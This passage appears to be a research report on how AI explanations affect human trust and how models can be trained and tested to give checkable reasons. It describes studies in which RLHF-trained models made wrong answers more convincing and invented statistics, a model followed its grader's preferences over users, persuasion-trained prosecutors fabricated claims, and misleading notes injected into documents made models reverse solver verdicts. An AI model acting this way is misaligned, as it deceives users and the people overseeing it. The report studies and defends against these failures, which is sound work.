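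The case for having users decide before they see the AI's advice rests on the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right. Seeing the advice first increased that share by 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians with written explanations. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups, so 19 points is about four people. The conditions for the final decision also differed, because only participants who had decided first could still see the AI's advice when they made it.

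Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation takes extra time on every case, including the many where the AI is right. A 30-second wait would take up a fifth of an MIT Solve screener's two and a half minutes per case. An organisation could ask for a first judgement only on a random sample of cases, or where a mistake would be serious. The random sample would also show how well staff do without the AI.

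### Explanations only when trust is low

A system could also show explanations only when they are most likely to correct a mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason matched explanations to users' trust, giving supporting reasons when a user rated their trust below 5 out of 10 and reasons for doubt when they rated it above 8. Always showing supporting reasons worked less well and made doctors' decisions less accurate.

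Another experiment tested this with a real language model, Llama 3.1, which helped people answer science questions. Thirty people saw only the model's answer and confidence, while another 30 also saw reasons that varied with their trust in the model. The results cover questions where the person and the model initially disagreed.

| Result | No added reasons | Reasons matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
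| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Making trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding also helped, as they accepted fewer wrong answers. Showing distrustful users a message that the AI was thinking had no such benefit.

The method requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the system. In the experiments, people learned the right answer after every question and then reported their trust, which few workplaces could arrange. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from past interactions, their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported.

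A more basic objection is that the system chooses its reasons to influence the user in a particular direction, so someone who distrusts it for good reason would see only arguments in its favour. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust. A safer version would keep the evidence for and against available at all times and vary only which part the user sees first, but it is unknown whether this would work as well.

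### A test before and after release

Since good designs can fail in a particular workplace, an organisation should test its display on its own staff and cases before release. It can mix recommendations it knows to be wrong with right ones, then randomly show them to staff with or without explanations. It should report acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately.

The best planted errors are ones the system made on earlier cases, because its future errors are likely to resemble them. The organisation can add invented errors to cover rare but serious mistakes, such as failing an application for not naming a clinic when the application names one on page 2. If there is no answer key, the organisation could use cases on which several experts independently agreed, though the results may not apply to borderline cases.

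In a test of the display, some of the wrong recommendations should come with convincing evidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest showing both right and wrong recommendations with supporting passages, passages that match only the topic, contradicting passages, and no passages. This would show whether a display helps people evaluate evidence or only reassures them that evidence exists.

Before the test, the organisation should decide how large a rise in accepted errors it would tolerate. Let p be the share of cases in which the system is right, and g the smallest increase in acceptance of right advice that would make the explanations worthwhile. If accepting a wrong recommendation does k times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the largest tolerable rise is

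m = g × p / [k × (1 − p)]

If a system is right 80 per cent of the time and g is 5 percentage points, m is 5 points when k is 4 and 2 points when k is 10. The display passes if the increase in accepted right advice is at least g and the confidence interval for the increase in accepted errors stays below m. Chanda and colleagues used a similar rule for CORA's own accuracy, requiring that citations reduce it by less than 1 percentage point, but didn't apply one to the physicians' acceptance of errors.

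If the limit m is 5 points and people accept about 60 per cent of wrong advice, each group would need to make about 1,200 independent decisions on wrong recommendations. If explanations raised acceptance of errors by 1 point, the upper bound of the one-sided interval would be about 4.3 points, and the display would pass the test for errors. If they raised it by 3 points, the upper bound would be about 6.3 points and the display would fail, even though the rise would not be significant in an ordinary test. A small organisation could use about 300 decisions per group if it set m at 10 points, but it would then risk approving a display that causes considerably more errors.

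The organisation should also record how long each decision takes and whether staff open the evidence. The test should use normal workloads, because a display that passes when people have five minutes per case may fail when they have only one minute.

The organisation should keep planting errors after release, because staff may check less as they get used to the system, and the model's errors may change after an update. Staff should know about the practice in advance, and the system should reveal each planted error straight after the decision, before it affects an applicant or a patient. A small random share of cases should still come without explanations, so that the organisation can tell whether a rise in accepted errors came from the explanations or from harder cases.

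Planted errors have to be rare, because staff who see more errors may start rejecting more good advice. If a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, planting an error in one case out of 50 roughly doubles the errors they see. But the fewer errors are planted, the longer it takes to measure how often staff accept them. At that rate, MIT Solve's 2,900 applications a year, with two screeners each, would provide about 116 decisions on planted errors, enough to estimate acceptance to within about 9 percentage points.

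When staff accept a planted error, the designer can use the log to help work out what to fix. If staff never opened the evidence, it may take too long to reach, or they may see no need for it. If they opened it and still accepted the error, the designer should check whether the passage seemed to prove more than it did.

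## Training and testing models to give reasons that can be checked

A display can only show the reasons a model generates, and training affects whether those reasons are easy to check or merely convincing. After a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. A scoring system rates the model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate each answer.

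### Rewarding answers that convince people

Suppose raters approve every right answer and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, they approve 70 per cent of its answers. Raising its accuracy to 60 per cent would raise approval to 76 per cent. But making its wrong answers convincing enough for raters to approve 60 per cent of them would raise approval to 80 per cent, with no gain in accuracy. Training on approval rewards both changes, and in this case it rewards the second more.

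In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with human judges. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, or to write computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

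| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. For programs, the judges' error rate rose by 14.4 points, almost exactly as much as their approval rate, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs.

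Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One judge cited statistics the model had made up as a reason for agreeing with it. Contradictions had helped some readers reject wrong answers in the experiment with the Theta system, and this kind of training would remove that clue.

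In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, however, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the training. The code cut the passages so short that about 87 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could only reward arguments for how they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human judgements.

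In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates raters who have no time to read a long source. Some raters do work that way, but the model being trained can't see the passage either, so it has no way to learn to answer correctly. The experiment therefore illustrates what can happen when neither the model nor its rater can establish the right answer, and is weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

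Other evidence supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 per cent of a model's responses earned the top rating after RLHF, an increase of 48 per cent. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements also became more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The researchers gave copies of the model opposite beliefs about what its grader preferred, and found that it often followed those preferences over the wishes of users or developers.

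In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, a London court, and rewarded them for raising a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a sceptical juror, the smallest model's average effect on that belief grew from 49 to 86 percentage points during training, while the number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six.

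Misrepresentation and invented evidence were among the tactics most strongly linked to a change in the juror's belief, but logical argument was also positively linked to it. The reward did not distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones. The best remedy combined instructions on acceptable tactics, some training on honest examples and penalties for dishonest tactics. Teaching the models to detect invented claims did not reliably help on its own. The juror was another language model, so people might have caught more of the invented claims.

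### Prover-verifier training

Rewarding right answers instead of convincing ones removes the incentive to defend errors, but it doesn't guarantee clear reasons. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. They checked whether another model gave the same answer when it saw only the reasoning as when it also saw the question. After training, the reasoning did worse on this measure in 17 of the tasks, and in 19 the model's answers depended less on its written reasoning. Adding both measures to the reward improved both without lowering accuracy.

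*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in school mathematics. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

Their alternative uses two models, a prover that writes solutions and a much smaller verifier that scores them:

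1. The prover writes several solutions to each of many problems with known answers.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. The prover trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a fresh verifier and repeat the process.

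The sneaky role produces errors that the current verifier misses, so the next verifier can learn to catch them. If v is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch, the helpful prover's reward is

v, if v is above 0 and the solution is correct

−v, if v is above 0 and the solution is wrong

−1, if v is 0 or below

A solution that scores 2 points above average gets a reward of 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. A reward based on approval alone would be 2 in both cases.

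Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which was much less accurate. People found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study may have had design flaws. The same caution applies to the finding that people's accuracy did not improve significantly when the prover was rewarded only for convincing the verifier.

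Training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier used a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60 per cent for the helpful prover and 80 per cent for the other model. Whether the lost accuracy is worth accepting depends on how well people check and how serious errors are.

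Suppose people accept everything from the more accurate model because they can't follow its reasons. Out of 100 answers, they accept 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones. With the legible model, suppose they accept 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, or 57 right and 8 wrong. If a wrong acceptance does k times as much harm as a right one does good, and rejecting an answer costs nothing, the legible model is better when

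57 − 8k > 80 − 20k

which means that k must be more than about 1.9.

Kim and Lee use two models to avoid most of the loss of accuracy that comes from training a model to be checkable. They first train a solver for accuracy, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answers. On their test, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 per cent. A single prover trained to be both correct and checkable was right only 22.3 per cent of the time. The translated solutions also appeared shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. The translator rewrites wrong solutions too, so the method helps only if the errors remain visible after translation.

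Other methods use models to judge whether reasoning is easy to follow. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that several other models could follow. Its legibility scores stayed high, whereas training for right answers alone lowered them by 2.1 points. However, an AI rater gave these scores. Stronger models may write reasoning that is harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 other models and asked them to finish the task. Reasoning from the highest-performing models helped least.

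### Why the method needs known answers

Prover-verifier training uses the right answer to teach the verifier which solutions are correct and to decide whether to reward or penalize the prover for a convincing solution. Without the right answer, training can reward the prover only for how convincing its solutions are.

That limits its use at an organisation like MIT Solve, where nobody has a list of the applications that deserve a reviewer's time. An expert panel could supply the labels, but the prover would learn to write convincing reasons for the panel's opinions, including its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on subjects with known answers will also write checkable reasons on other subjects, but they trained on only one set of problems and did not test this.

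*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) extends the approach to mathematical proofs, which can't be graded by comparing a final number. A trained verifier scores the whole proof, and the model that wrote it is rewarded for a high score and for assessing its own proof accurately. The second reward was added because the model tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier did not. This method needs a reliable grader instead of an answer key, and such a grader is easier to build for proofs than for funding proposals.

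### Testing whether the cited factors mattered

A solution can be easy to check without describing how the model reached its answer, especially if a translator wrote the solution afterwards. Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by changing a factor the explanation cites and seeing whether the answer changes.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did this with eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, a model matched an invented client to one of 13 financial advisers, using 18 facts about the client, and named the three facts that had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time, for example by moving the client's age to the opposite end of the scale. They also tried keeping one fact and hiding the other 17. Each version ran three times, which gave two scores for every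 fact:

necessity = share of runs in which changing only this fact changed the recommendation

sufficiency = share of runs in which keeping only this fact preserved the recommendation

In a second task, the models rated how risky a user's request to a chatbot was and named the main reasons. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Result | Choosing an adviser | Rating a request |
|---|---|---|
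| Rank correlation between cited order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation between cited order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| A factor left out was more necessary than one cited | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| A factor left out was more sufficient than one cited | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The explanations were informative but incomplete. If no facts tied, a model picking three of the 18 client facts at random would leave out a fact stronger than one it picked in 815 of the 816 possible choices. The models did far better, but the strongest fact they left out had an average necessity of 0.698, close to the 0.731 of the fact they cited first. Omission rates were lower for requests, partly because each request had at most four risk factors.

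The comparison is somewhat too strict, because it sets the highest of 15 uncited scores against the lowest of three cited ones, and each score comes from only three runs. It can also miss factors whose effects overlap. If a client's income and assets both favor the same adviser, changing either one alone may leave the recommendation the same, and both will look unnecessary.

GPT-5.4 omitted facts less often when it reasoned more before choosing an adviser. It left out a more sufficient fact in 76 per cent of cases without reasoning and in 40 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the cited facts did not improve as steadily.

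Different tests of faithfulness don't necessarily agree. In some, researchers cut a model's reasoning short or insert a mistake into it, then check whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that training a model to do better on one such test did not consistently improve its results on others. A high score may therefore mean only that the model has learned to pass that test.

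### Faithful reasons for wrong answers

A faithful explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell a loan officer that a mistaken recommendation to reject an applicant was based on credit history. Useful facts can also appear in an unfaithful explanation, which might mention that a clinic is missing even though this played no part in the recommendation.

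Faithfulness tests can't identify either case, because they compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, not with the right answer. Pawar and colleagues note that they didn't assess whether the recommendations were good or whether the explanations helped anyone decide.

The points an explanation leaves out may matter more to the reader. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often answers that people judged correct were wrong. The rate was highest when explanations argued only for the AI's answer, and lowest when they gave points for and against it.

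### Reporting a solver's result in words

A program can prove the answer to some questions. A hospital might want to know whether any rota can satisfy all its rules on rest and staffing. A language model translates the rules into a logical formula, and a program called a solver works out whether the formula can be satisfied. The solver also produces a certificate, which a separate program can check. The language model then writes the answer for the user. The certificate covers the solver's result, but not the language model's translation of the rules or its written answer.

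Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested how accurately five fairly small open models reported verdicts that the researchers had already verified. Under neutral conditions, four models never got the verdict wrong, and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 cases.

The researchers then added misleading text to the material the models read, such as a note claiming that the verdict came from an outdated version of the problem. The models gave the opposite conclusion 61 per cent of the time. In more than half of these cases, they stated the solver's verdict correctly before drawing the wrong conclusion from it, so checking only the stated verdict would have missed the error. Warning the models about untrusted text reduced reversals to 14 per cent, but a note written to counter the warning raised them to 43 per cent.

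Misreporting was therefore rare unless someone interfered. But interference is a realistic risk when a system reads documents from people who want a particular answer, such as funding applicants. The experiment didn't include the largest commercial models, which might resist interference better.

Huang and Deng's remedy is to have an ordinary program state the conclusion instead of the language model. If the solver finds that nothing satisfies the formula, the program prints "No rota satisfies these rules". They prove that this removes all reversals, provided that the formula represents the question correctly and the verdict settles the answer. The language model can still add a commentary, but the certificate doesn't cover it. For example, the model could wrongly claim that the night-shift rule causes the conflict, even though the proof that no rota works is correct. Many solvers can list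 a set of conflicting rules, and the program could print that list too.

A model's prose can also contradict its own verdict without any interference. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives examples from a model that marked mathematics solutions. In one, the correct answer was 48, and the model rightly labelled an answer of 54 as incorrect but ended its feedback with "Therefore, the final answer is actually correct." The examples don't show how often this happens, but they are a reason to compare a model's label with its explanation automatically and to withhold the explanation when they conflict.

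### Why scores for text quality are not enough

Developers often evaluate explanations by having a language model score them. Oshchepkov and Tommasel (2026) show in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* that these scores can be misleading. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rate explanations of song and film recommendations from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy.

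One of the researchers' systems recommended whatever was most popular, regardless of users' tastes. When they used a fixed template to explain this, the average score was 1.93 for songs and 2.34 for films. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations and was given information about the user's tastes, the scores were between 4.03 and 4.18, close to those for personalised recommendations. Yet only 13 per cent of the songs this system recommended appeared in the listening history held back for testing, compared with 31 and 37 per cent for the two personalised systems.

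Even the accuracy score for songs rose, from 2.76 to at least 4.59. It measured whether the text matched the user's known tastes, so an explanation could score well by linking a popular song to those tastes, even though they had played no part in the recommendation. Scores on older measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, tended to be lower when the judged quality was higher. No users took part, and the same model wrote and scored many of the explanations.

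Scoring an explanation's text alone can't measure its usefulness, because the same well-written paragraph can help a reader accept a right recommendation and stop them from rejecting a wrong one. Similarly, in Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, narratives made simulated participants more confident but not significantly more accurate.

The difference between text quality and usefulness matters even more if developers use the scores as a reward. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges, too, can be misled by explanations that merely sound right. Training a model on such a judge's scores would reward those explanations, just as training on the approval of hurried people would. Roytburg and Sridhar also found that openly available reward models did not favour the reasoning that was most useful to weaker models, so reasons that earn a higher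 reward are not necessarily easier to check.
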